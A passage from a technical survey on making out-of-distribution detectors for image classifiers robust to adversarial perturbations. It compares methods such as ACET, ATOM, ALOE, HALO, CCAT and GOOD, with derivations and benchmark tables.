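| A single weight of 20, the rest zero | 0.55 | 0.998 | above 0.9999 |

A deep network can do worse than this. If a linear classifier's confidence is constant inside a small ball around an outlier, it is constant everywhere, but a ReLU network's confidence can rise steeply just outside the ball. In the earlier example of a unit that switches on once the average brightness passes 0.6, the confidence is exactly 0.5 throughout a small ball around a darker outlier and reaches 0.993 when the image brightens by 0.3.

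A network can also do better than the linear classifier. Let $s$ be the change in $g$ under the linear classifier, and suppose the network computes $\max\{0, s\} - \max\{0, s - 0.2\}$ instead. Its output equals $s$ from 0 to 0.2 and stays at 0.2 for larger $s$, so brightening the image by 0.3 leaves the confidence at 0.55. Both networks do equally well on the training loss inside the ball, so the loss does not favor the safer one.

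### A bound on the gap between two threat models

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, studied this problem formally for classifiers under attacks on normal inputs. Their argument also works for outliers. Let $S(z)$ be the set of changed images used in training and $T(z)$ a larger set available to the real adversary, where both contain the outlier $z$ itself. The worst-case loss on a set $N$ is

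$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{u \in N(z)} L_{out}(f, u)\right].$$

Dai and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier. They define the *variation* of the features as the largest distance between the features of any two images in the set, averaged over inputs:

$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{u, v \in N(z)} \lVert h(u) - h(v) \rVert_2\right].$$

Their theorem assumes that the final classifier's output changes by at most $\sigma$ per unit of change in the features, and the loss by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in that output. Then

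$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h, T).$$

The proof bounds the gap for each outlier $z$, then averages over outliers. The worst loss in $S(z)$ is at least the loss at $z$, so the gap is at most the loss at the worst image in $T(z)$ minus the loss at $z$. Both images belong to $T(z)$, so their features differ by at most the largest distance in that set. The two constants convert this distance into a bound on the difference in loss.

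The bound depends on how far a change moves the features, regardless of its size in pixels. It can be very loose, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. For the linear classifier with same-sign weights, if the features are the logits and $T$ adds brightness changes of up to 0.3 in either direction, the bound on the increase in log confidence is 12. The true increase is 0.60, and with two classes it can never exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

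A developer who doesn't know $T$ can't measure $V(h, T)$ either. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an *expansion function*, an increasing function $s$ that approaches zero as its input does and satisfies $V(h, T) \le s(V(h, S))$ for every feature extractor under consideration. If such a function exists, reducing variation over the training changes $S$ also limits variation over the larger set $T$. For the linear classifier, $s(x) = 30x$ works, because every brightness change of up to 0.3 lies inside an ℓ∞ ball with 30 times the radius of the training ball. They also prove that a linear expansion function exists between ℓp balls if the features are linear and the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of the weight matrix is bounded.

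No expansion function exists in general if $S$ contains only the unaltered input, because the variation on $S$ is zero for every network while the variation on $T$ can be anything. This applies to CEDA and Outlier Exposure, which train only on unaltered outliers.

Dai and colleagues leave open whether neural networks have an expansion function. The brightness example shows that ReLU networks as a whole don't have one for that outlier, because the variation is zero in the small ball but large under brightness changes. Whether protection carries over therefore depends on which ReLU network the training produces.

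### How trained networks behave outside the ball

To measure this, Dai and colleagues adversarially trained 15 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and saved snapshots at several points in training, 315 for each training norm. For each pair of threat models, they found the smallest slope $c$ for which the variation on the larger set never exceeded $c$ times the variation on the training set. The last column gives the largest slope a linear network could have, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

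| Training set of changes | Larger set | Measured slope | Linear maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 1.72 | 2 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.14 | 2 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Training set plus ℓ2, 0.5 | 1.00 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Training set plus ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16.12 | 3.5 |

Doubling the radius increased the variation by less than it would in a linear network. Going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ increased it by up to 16 times, well over four times the linear maximum. Trained networks can apparently do better or worse than the linear example, depending on the direction of the mismatch. The three figures that involve ℓ2 balls may be unreliable, because Dai and colleagues used a gradient search to find the variation, and all three could arise if the search underestimated the variation on those balls.

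Their classification results also vary a lot between attack families. One ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 images attacked within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, classified 47.5% of images correctly under that attack. Letting the adversary also recolour the images did not change the accuracy. Raising the radius to 12/255 reduced it to 28.1%, and adding small spatial distortions to the original attack reduced it to 4.4%. ACET showed the opposite pattern in the tests by Yoon and colleagues, where it helped under geometric changes but not under colour changes. The two experiments differ in the inputs attacked and the exact changes allowed, but they don't support a general rule that ℓ∞ training protects better against colour changes than geometric ones, or the reverse.

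Penalizing variation inside the training ball raised accuracy under spatial distortions from 4.4% to 18.6%, which supports the idea that variation matters. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%, and accuracy with an added ℓ2 attack of radius 1 didn't improve. ACET already has a similar effect around its training outliers. If the highest confidence in a ball is close to $1/K$, the logits must be nearly equal at every point in it, so their differences can't vary much.

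### Training outliers that are too easy

A detector may also fail because its training outliers were too easy to reject. Chen and colleagues tested this with ATOM, which selects outliers that the current network comes close to accepting and trains on attacked versions of them. They removed the selection and the attack in turn. "Attack only" trains on attacked outliers chosen at random, and "hard outliers only", which they call NTOM, trains on the selected outliers without attacking them. The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted (FPR at 95% TPR), averaged over six collections.

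| Normal data | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | ℓ∞ attack | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Attack only | 2.65 | 42.28 | 44.31 | 65.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard outliers only (NTOM) | 1.87 | 30.58 | 99.90 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both (ATOM) | 1.69 | 25.26 | 20.55 | 38.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Attack only | 51.50 | 99.70 | 70.33 | 99.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard outliers only (NTOM) | 36.94 | 98.17 | 99.97 | 100.00 |
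| CIFAR-100 | Both (ATOM) | 32.30 | 93.15 | 38.72 | 93.44 |

Selecting hard outliers gives most of the protection against corruptions but almost none against the ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-10, NTOM's AUROC is 94.7% on corrupted outliers and 1.2% on outliers under the ℓ∞ attack.

The CIFAR-100 error rates under corruptions are all so close to 100% that AUROC is more informative. AUROC is 58.6% with the attack only, 65.7% with hard outliers only and 72.0% with both, so adding the attack to hard outliers raises it by about 6 points.

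One explanation for this pattern is that training on hard outliers moves the detector's boundary closer to the normal images, which leaves outliers far enough from the boundary to still be detected after any of the 75 fixed corruptions. An ℓ∞ attack instead searches for the direction in which the confidence rises fastest, and training on unaltered images does not protect against changes in that direction, however hard the images are.

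Chen and colleagues also varied how hard the outliers were. ATOM ranks candidate outliers from hardest to easiest and can skip a share $q$ at the top, because the very hardest may be pictures of normal classes. These are the percentages accepted on CIFAR-10:

| Share skipped, $q$ | Corrupted | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.46 | 36.80 |
| 0.125 | 25.26 | 20.55 |
| 0.25 | 22.71 | 24.93 |
| 0.5 | 33.93 | 22.39 |
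| 0.75 | 41.02 | 21.87 |

Raising $q$ from 0.25 to 0.75, which makes the outliers easier, nearly doubles the error under corruptions but makes no clear difference to the error under the ℓ∞ attack. The other datasets don't support the explanation that training on the attack protects against small perturbations while hard outliers protect against everything else. Hard outliers can clearly matter for both. On SVHN, going from the hardest outliers to $q = 0.75$ raised the error from 5.5% to 51.3% under corruptions and from 7.0% to 66.2% under the ℓ∞ attack.

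The source of the training outliers matters at least as much. ATOM accepted 96.3% of SVHN's outliers under the combined attack when it trained on Tiny Images and 7.3% when it trained on ImageNet-RC, with nothing else changed. If small balls fully explained failed transfer, changing the images at their centres shouldn't help this much.

### Why easy outliers leave bad detectors in place

Chen and colleagues explain the value of hard outliers with a simple model. In it, normal inputs form a round cloud, and a detector accepts every input within some distance of a learned centre. Suppose the normal inputs are numbers between −1 and 1 and the detector accepts everything within 1.5 of its centre. A good detector is centred at 0, and a bad one at 1.

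A training outlier at 100 doesn't help to choose between the good detector and the bad one, because both reject it. An outlier at 2 does help, because only the good detector rejects it. A normal input at −0.8 that is mislabelled as an outlier makes the bad detector look better, because only the bad detector rejects it. If most of the outliers are like the one at 100, as Chen and colleagues assume in their model, the training data provide little evidence about the right centre.

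The guarantee for this model covers any test outliers that mostly stay outside a somewhat larger ball around the normal data, including rotated or recoloured ones. Protection carries over because the model accepts only inputs in a bounded region around the normal data, regardless of how the adversary produced them.

A ReLU classifier has no such built-in limit. Hein and colleagues proved that it becomes confident on almost every input that is scaled up far enough. Training on outliers has to lower its confidence in each direction separately, and a different kind of attack may still succeed in any direction the outliers miss.

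### Features that a search can reproduce

Some detectors respond to a property of the image that small perturbations can hardly change but a colour filter can. Three of the weaker detectors tested by Yoon and colleagues are clear examples. Glow and PixelCNN++ are generative models that score an image by its likelihood, and the autoencoder scores it by how well it can reconstruct it. Earlier research had shown that all three mistake very simple images, such as blurry or single-coloured ones, for normal images. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and celebrity faces as outliers, their AUCs were:

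| Detector | Unaltered | ℓ∞, radius 0.01 | Affine changes | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.542 | 0.547 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.639 | 0.644 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| Autoencoder | 0.533 | 0.401 | 0.159 | 0.001 |

These detectors perform poorly even without an attack. The ℓ∞ attack makes Glow and PixelCNN++ no worse, but adjusting four colour settings reduces the performance of all three detectors to almost zero. Lower contrast and saturation make a face simpler, and these detectors wrongly rate simpler images as more normal. The ℓ∞ attack changes each pixel by at most 0.01, which can't simplify a picture much. It also used only the detectors' scores, so a gradient attack might have done more damage, but an evaluator who relied on the ℓ∞ test would have missed the detectors' main weakness.

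Something similar may explain ACET's failures, but this is less certain. ACET has to stay confident on normal images, so it must respond to some of the colours, textures and shapes of its classes, which it learns from the same normal images as CEDA. If a colour search can give an image of a house number the colours of a CIFAR-10 class, both networks may become more confident, and training on outliers attacked within a small ball would do little to prevent this. That would explain why ACET has no advantage over CEDA under colour changes.

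The only direct evidence for this explanation in ACET's case is that the generated faces it accepted tended to share an expression. An evaluator could test the explanation by changing only the expression on those faces, for example to a neutral one, and checking whether the confidence falls. If it doesn't, the expression was probably incidental.

### The evidence that low confidence does extend

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, make the best case for transfer. Their method, CCAT, attacks normal images instead of outliers, but it also teaches low confidence inside an ℓ∞ ball. For a normal image with label $y$ and a perturbation $\delta$, the network learns the target distribution

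$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \left(1 - \lambda(\delta)\right)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}.$$

Here $\text{onehot}(y)$ gives the correct class a probability of 1 and all others 0. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class falls from 1 at the original image to 0.41 at a tenth of the radius, and is barely above the minimum of 0.1 by half the radius. The network then rejects attacked images because its confidence on them is low.

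Stutz and colleagues argue that this behaviour is easier to extend than the high confidence that ordinary adversarial training requires. A network can't sensibly stay confident in one class in every direction, because moving far enough from the original image eventually leads to images of other classes, but it can stay unsure until the input gets close to another normal image. Confidence also drops steeply near the original image, so the output is almost flat at the edge of the ball, and nothing in the training objective pushes confidence back up outside it.

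Training used only ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.03, while testing covered several other norms. An ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes, and an ℓ0 ball limits the number of changed pixels. The table gives the error rate (%) on accepted images at a threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified normal images. "AT" is ordinary adversarial training with half of each batch attacked.

| Test attack | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
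|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| ℓ2, 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| ℓ1, 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| ℓ0, 10 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

CCAT does much better than ordinary adversarial training on all three norms it was not trained on. Doubling the attack's ℓ∞ radius hurts CCAT only moderately on SVHN, but makes it fail almost as badly as ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

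The test closest to ACET's task used noise images that an attack had altered to raise the model's confidence. Models trained with CCAT accepted none of these images on MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10, although their training had included no outliers. Models trained with ordinary adversarial training accepted between 75% and 100%. The low confidence that CCAT models learned around normal images therefore seemed to extend to noise.

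### A stronger attack on the same method

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, retrained CCAT with its original recipe and tested it against a different attack. The original PGD attack maximizes the confidence in a wrong class and undoes any step that fails to raise it. Their replacement has the same objective, but it tries several step sizes and keeps the best result for each image. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly without an attack and for which the attack finds no altered version that the network accepts under a wrong label. Training used the smaller radius in each pair.

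| Data | ℓ∞ radius | CCAT, original PGD attack | CCAT, stronger attack | AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 85.3 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 64.1 | 45.3 | 45.1 |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 62.3 | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.7 | 27.7 | 47.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 38.2 | 8.8 | 10.8 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the apparent protection at the larger radius almost disappears, and CCAT does slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training. Further attacks reduce CCAT's SVHN figure to 5.5%. On MNIST, CCAT keeps most of its protection, while ordinary adversarial training keeps none. Low confidence can therefore extend past the training radius, but on the two harder datasets most of the evidence for this came from an attack that was too weak.

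In the original results, doubling the radius on SVHN lowered CCAT's score by less than two points, which is suspiciously little for an adversary with so much more freedom. The results for ordinary adversarial training agree well between the two papers, at about 88% error on SVHN at the larger radius, and only CCAT's changed greatly. This is what one would expect if flat regions of low confidence had hidden the gradient from the first attack. Stutz and colleagues had already found CCAT hard to attack, since their best single attack on SVHN produced 23.6% error at the training radius, compared with 39.1% for all their attacks together.

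The stronger attack covered only ℓ∞ balls around normal images. CCAT's results for other norms and for noise may be correct, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear because the searches that produced them could have failed in the same way.

CCAT also gets some of its robustness by rejecting almost any alteration. For 99.3% of MNIST test images, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues found a change of at most 0.02 per pixel that made CCAT reject the image. This is a serious drawback for a classifier that should tolerate a little noise. The equivalent behaviour does no harm in ACET, which should reject altered outliers anyway.

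Another criticism of CCAT applies less to ACET. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that CCAT calibrates the probability of the true class in training but rejects inputs using the largest probability of any class. When an image is misclassified, the largest probability belongs to a wrong class and may not be calibrated. Outliers have no true class, and ACET's original loss directly reduces the largest probability, which is also the detector's score.

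The problem of hidden gradients applies to ACET because it is also designed to produce flat regions of low confidence. The most reliable evidence on whether protection transfers is therefore the exhaustive test with 75 corruptions, where ACET's results were mixed.

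## Methods that extend the protection, and what each one covers

During training, ACET attacks only outliers, searches only a small ball around each one, and doesn't prove that it found the point where confidence is highest. To address these limits, some later methods train on harder outliers or attack the normal images as well, and others prove an upper bound on the confidence. None of the methods below trains against an adversary who can rotate or recolour a picture.

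### Selecting hard outliers

Chen and colleagues developed ATOM, short for adversarial training with informative outlier mining. It gives the network an extra class, numbered $K+1$, for outliers. The detector rejects an input if the probability of this class reaches a threshold, and otherwise the most probable of the $K$ normal classes is the label. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{CE}(Y, f(X))\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{u \in B_\varepsilon(Z)} L_{CE}(K+1, f(u))\right].$$

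The adversary's task in ATOM differs slightly from the one in ACET. An outlier whose probability is spread evenly over ten normal classes has a confidence of only 0.1, so an ACET detector would reject it, but ATOM would accept it because the probability of the outlier class is close to zero.

The larger change is in the choice of training outliers. For CIFAR-10, each epoch runs as follows.

1. Draw $N = 400{,}000$ random images from the outlier collection.
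2. Run the current network on each of them and record the probability of the outlier class.
3. Sort the images by this probability, lowest first, so that the hardest outliers are at the top.
4. Skip the first $qN = 0.125 \times 400{,}000 = 50{,}000$ images, which may show normal classes, and keep the next $n = 100{,}000$. The easiest 250,000 are dropped.
5. Train for one epoch on the labelled images and the selected outliers, using PGD on half of the outliers in each batch and leaving the other half unaltered.

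Chen and colleagues used held-out Tiny Images to choose $q$, settling on 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. With ImageNet-RC, which contains far fewer near-duplicates of the normal images, skipping nothing worked best. On CIFAR-100, switching to ImageNet-RC also cut the share of unaltered outliers accepted from 32.3% to 15.5%.

Mining adds fairly little compute. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so scoring 400,000 candidates adds eight forward passes per training image and no backward passes. If the attack takes five steps, as in Chen and colleagues' ACET runs, training needs another eight full passes. ACET with a 40-step attack needs 42 full passes, but the difference comes from the attack length.

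Chen and colleagues also prove that mining can reduce the number of normal images needed, in a model where normal inputs form a round cloud. With inputs of $d$ dimensions, the number falls in one case from the order of $d^{3/4}$ to $d^{1/2}$. For 3,072 pixel values, that is a drop from about 412 to 55, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, their general bound on the number of outliers needed grows like $e^{C\sqrt{d}}$ in this case, which is about $10^{24}$ if the constant $C$ is 1. Far fewer are enough if the useful outliers surround the normal data evenly. The proof supports the idea of mining, but it doesn't show how much data to collect in practice.

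ATOM accepted fewer attacked and corrupted outliers than ACET. Like ACET, though, it attacks only outliers during training, so it offers almost no protection against an adversary who tries to get legitimate images rejected.

### Attacking normal images as well

The obvious extension is to attack both kinds of input in training. ALOE, from the same team as ATOM, and RATIO, from Augustin and colleagues, both minimize

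$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{u \in B_\varepsilon(X)} L_{CE}(Y, f(u))\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{u \in B_\varepsilon(Z)} L_{OE}(f, u)\right].$$

ALOE and RATIO both combine ordinary adversarial training with the cross-entropy form of the ACET loss. ALOE limits perturbations to an ℓ∞ ball and RATIO to an ℓ2 ball. With ten attack steps and as many outliers as normal images, each method takes 22 passes per training image, compared with 12 for ACET.

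Robustness to attacks on normal inputs and robustness to attacks on outliers both depend on the gap between the two groups, so increasing one can reduce the other. Suppose each input is a single number, with normal inputs between 0 and 1 and outliers between 2 and 3. If the adversary can move any input by 0.4, a boundary anywhere from 1.4 to 1.6 is safe against both attacks. If the adversary can move inputs by 0.6, no boundary is safe against both, because it would have to be above 1.6 for the normal inputs and below 1.4 for the outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a two-dimensional experiment, where attacking only the outliers in training tightened the boundary around the normal data and left less room for attacked normal inputs.

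They also criticize ALOE's original tests on CIFAR-10, which used a radius of only 1/255, far below the 8/255 of their own test.

### A discriminator trained on robust features

Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), separates detection from classification. It starts with a classifier that already resists attacks on normal images and removes the last layer, which leaves a feature extractor $h$. A second, small network, the discriminator $D$, reads the features and outputs the probability that the input is normal. A third network, the generator $G$, turns random numbers $v$ into artificial features and tries to make the discriminator accept them. The discriminator maximizes

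$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \min_{u \in B_\varepsilon(X)} D(h(u))\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - \max_{u \in B_\varepsilon(Z)} D(h(u))\right)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(v))\right)\right],$$

and the generator minimizes it. In their experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, and the real outliers were photographs of food.

PGD attacks the normal images and the real outliers, but not the generated features. The generator already searches for features that fool the discriminator, and attacking them as well made the detector worse. The generator is meant to cover kinds of outlier that the food photographs miss. It produces features instead of images because features have far fewer dimensions and are easier to generate.

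On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ATD had an AUROC of 94.3% on unaltered inputs, 83.7% with normal inputs attacked, 86.2% with outliers attacked and 69.3% with both attacked. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 87.7%, 73.4%, 73.9% and 55.3%. Most of the robustness depends on the extractor. With features from an ordinary classifier, the CIFAR-10 AUROC with both attacked fell to 2.9%. With the robust extractor but no attacks in the discriminator's training, it was 51.1%.

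The discriminator trains for only 20 epochs, so most of the compute goes into training the robust extractor. A developer who already has an adversarially trained classifier could add ATD with fairly little extra compute.

### Separate terms for accuracy and stability

HALO, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues published in 2025, returns to a single network but changes the loss. ALOE trains on the worst version of each image and never on the original. HALO trains on the original and adds a penalty for how much an attack can change the output. This follows TRADES, an earlier method for robust classification. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

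$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero if the two sets of class probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The losses for a normal image $x$ with label $y$ and for an outlier $z$ are

$$\ell_{in} = L_{CE}(y, f(x)) + \beta \max_{u \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}(p(x), p(u)) + \gamma\, L_{CE}(\tilde{y}, f(\tilde{x})),$$

$$\ell_{out} = \mathrm{KL}(p(z), \mathcal{U}) + \beta \max_{u \in B_\varepsilon(z)} \mathrm{KL}(p(z), p(u)),$$

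where $\mathcal{U}$ gives every class a probability of $1/K$. Training minimizes the average of $\ell_{in}$ plus $\eta$ times the average of $\ell_{out}$, with $\eta = 2$, $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ by default.

The last term of $\ell_{in}$ is the *helper* loss. If the attack found the perturbation $\delta$, the helper image $\tilde{x}$ is $x + 2\delta$, twice as far from the original. Its label $\tilde{y}$ is the class that a non-robust network assigns to $x + \delta$. Adversarial training tends to keep the prediction constant further out than necessary, which reduces accuracy, and the helper loss counteracts this. That has a drawback under a wider threat model, because the loss is designed to discourage stability beyond the training radius. It applies only to normal images, so it shouldn't directly weaken protection around outliers.

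Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained several methods on the same outliers, a subset of ImageNet, and attacked them with 40 PGD steps at 8/255. These are the CIFAR-10 AUROCs in per cent, averaged over the six outlier collections:

| Method | Unaltered | Normal inputs attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
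| TRADES (no outliers in training) | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

HALO is best in all three attacked columns but does about five points worse than Outlier Exposure and ATOM on unaltered inputs. ALOE does slightly worse than TRADES under every attack, even though it, unlike TRADES, trains on attacked outliers. The form of the loss seems to matter as much as which inputs are attacked during training.

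ATD's averages depend heavily on MNIST, where it reaches 95.5% with both kinds of input attacked. Without MNIST, ATD averages 39.6% under this combined attack, and HALO averages 58.8%.

ATD's original feature extractor was also trained on a large set of extra images with automatically assigned labels, which the other methods in the original comparison didn't have. The table uses an extractor trained without them. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave both methods the extra images, ATD averaged 59.1% under the combined attack and HALO averaged 60.8%, so most of HALO's lead disappeared. Developers with plenty of additional data therefore have less reason to prefer HALO.

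The attack in these tests seems reasonably strong for its radius. Increasing the attack from 40 to 120 steps lowered HALO's AUROC by less than 0.1 points, and a gradient-free search and adversarial images transferred from ATD were both less effective than PGD. HALO kept its lead at other radii, except that ATOM was slightly better against attacks on outliers at 1/255.

HALO scores inputs with GEN, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. Using plain confidence instead lowers the AUROC only slightly when outliers are attacked, from 80.0% to 78.5%.

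Training HALO with a ten-step attack takes about 25 passes per image, and the ordinary network that labels the helper images must also be trained. HALO's main limitation is the difficulty of the data. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, no method reached an AUROC above 50% when both kinds of input were attacked.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues didn't include ACET in the comparison. ATOM is the most similar method in the table, and its results show what to expect from a method that attacks only outliers.

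### A provable bound on the confidence

All the methods described so far rely on PGD in training and testing, so their robustness figures could fall if someone finds a better attack. GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), from Bitterwolf and colleagues, replaces the attack with a calculated upper bound on the model's confidence, which no perturbation inside the ball can exceed.

The calculation is called *interval bound propagation*. It starts with the range of each pixel, from $x_j - \varepsilon$ to $x_j + \varepsilon$, and works out a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. Suppose each value $z_j$ in one layer lies between $\underline{z}_j$ and $\overline{z}_j$. A unit in the next layer computes $s = \sum_j w_j z_j + b$. This sum is largest when every value with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every value with a negative weight is at its lower limit,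 so

$$\overline{s} = \sum_j \max(w_j, 0)\,\overline{z}_j + \sum_j \min(w_j, 0)\,\underline{z}_j + b,$$

$$\underline{s} = \sum_j \max(w_j, 0)\,\underline{z}_j + \sum_j \min(w_j, 0)\,\overline{z}_j + b.$$

ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both limits gives the range of the unit's output.

At the last layer, the difference between two logits, $f_k - f_l$, is itself a weighted sum of the last hidden values. The same rule gives an upper limit $U_{kl}$ for it, with $U_{kk} = 0$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{f_k}$ turns the probability of class $k$ into $1 / \sum_l e^{-(f_k - f_l)}$, which grows with each difference. For every image $u$ in the ball, therefore,

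$$\max_k p_k(u) \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-U_{kl}}}.$$

### An example with two hidden units

Take an outlier with two pixels, $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, and a radius of 0.1, so each pixel ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The hidden units are

$$h_1 = \max\{0,\, 2x_1 + x_2 - 1\}, \qquad h_2 = \max\{0,\, 2x_1 - x_2\},$$

and the logits are $f_1 = 2h_1$ and $f_2 = 2h_2$. The upper limit of $h_1$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.8$. For $h_2$, the negative weight on $x_2$ calls for its lower limit, which gives $2 \times 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.8$.

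| Quantity | At the outlier | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| $f_1 - f_2$ | 0 | −1.2 | 1.2 |

The confidence is 0.5 at the outlier, and the bound for the whole ball is $1/(1 + e^{-1.2})$, or about 0.77.

The true maximum is lower. Both units are on throughout the ball, so the difference simplifies to $f_1 - f_2 = 4x_2 - 2$, which never exceeds 0.4. The highest confidence is therefore about 0.60. The bound is too high because it combines the largest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 0.6$, with the smallest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 0.4$, and no single image can have both values of $x_1$.

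This error grows with the size of the network. Here, two layers turn a pixel range of width 0.2 into a logit range of width 2.4. An ordinary network has thousands of weights per unit and several more layers, which makes the limits so wide that the confidence bound is almost 1.

### Training the bound down

GOOD therefore makes the bound part of the training loss. Let $U$ be the largest of all the $U_{kl}$. The outlier loss is

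$$L_{CUB} = \log\left(\frac{U^2}{2} + 1\right).$$

Early in training, $U$ can be orders of magnitude larger than the loss on normal images. The logarithm turns a $U$ of 1,000 into a loss of about 13. When $U$ is small, the loss is close to $U^2/2$, so reducing $U$ further still lowers the loss.

Switching on this loss all at once can make the network predict equal probabilities for every input and never recover. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues started from a trained CEDA network and gradually raised the radius over about 200 epochs and λ over about 300. The whole run took 900 epochs, compared with 100 for ACET.

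Despite the difference in these numbers, GOOD and ACET need similar amounts of computation, because computing GOOD's limits takes only about as much work as two ordinary passes, while ACET's attack takes 40. By a rough count, GOOD needs 3,500 passes per training image, including the CEDA run, and ACET needs 4,200.

This guarantee barely lowers accuracy, unlike guarantees for robust classification. Bitterwolf and colleagues report 90.1% on CIFAR-10 for one of their GOOD networks, the same as for ordinary training. Other researchers used interval bounds to protect normal images and got 71.2% on the same dataset, at a slightly smaller radius. A robust classifier has to keep the right label throughout a ball around every normal image, even though images of different classes can be close together, whereas GOOD only has to keep confidence low around outliers.

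### Leaving out the hardest outliers

Full GOOD training penalizes every outlier with a high confidence bound, which makes contaminated outliers especially harmful. *Quantile-GOOD* drops the guarantee for the outliers with the highest bounds. In each batch, it sorts the outliers by $L_{CUB}$ and applies the loss with the full radius only to the share $q$ with the lowest values. The rest get the same loss with a radius of zero, which trains the network to give low confidence on the unperturbed image only. In a batch with 128 outliers and $q = 0.8$, 102 images get the full radius and 26 get a radius of zero. ATOM instead leaves the most suspicious outliers out of training completely.

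The table shows the trade-off for CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images as outliers and a radius of 0.01. The *guaranteed* AUROC uses the upper bound on each outlier's confidence. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD, $q = 0.2$ | 90.3 | 32.4 | 11.8 |
| GOOD, $q = 0.6$ | 88.6 | 42.6 | 34.9 |
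| GOOD, $q = 0.8$ (GOOD80) | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, $q = 0.9$ | 81.7 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| GOOD, $q = 1$ | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

Raising $q$ to 1 gives the best guarantee but makes the detector much worse than an ordinary network at detecting unaltered outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD80 arguably the best compromise.

### What a guaranteed AUROC of 0 means

ACET's guaranteed AUROC is 0 because the calculated upper bound on confidence for practically every outlier is higher than the confidence of practically every normal image. The calculation therefore can't rule out complete failure, but it doesn't show that an attack succeeded. In the two-unit example, the outlier's upper bound is 0.77, although no image in the ball has a confidence above 0.60. If all normal inputs had a confidence of 0.7, the guaranteed AUROC would be 0 even though the true worst-case AUROC would be 1.

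The true worst-case value lies between the guaranteed figure and the figure measured under attack, apart from small sampling differences. That range is 0 to 74.5% for ACET and 42.3% to 48.2% for GOOD80. ACET may well be more robust in practice, since it scored 26 points higher under a strong attack, but GOOD80's worst case is known much more precisely. Although GOOD80's guaranteed 42.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing, it proves that GOOD80 has a better worst case than Outlier Exposure, which an actual attack reduced to 11.0%.

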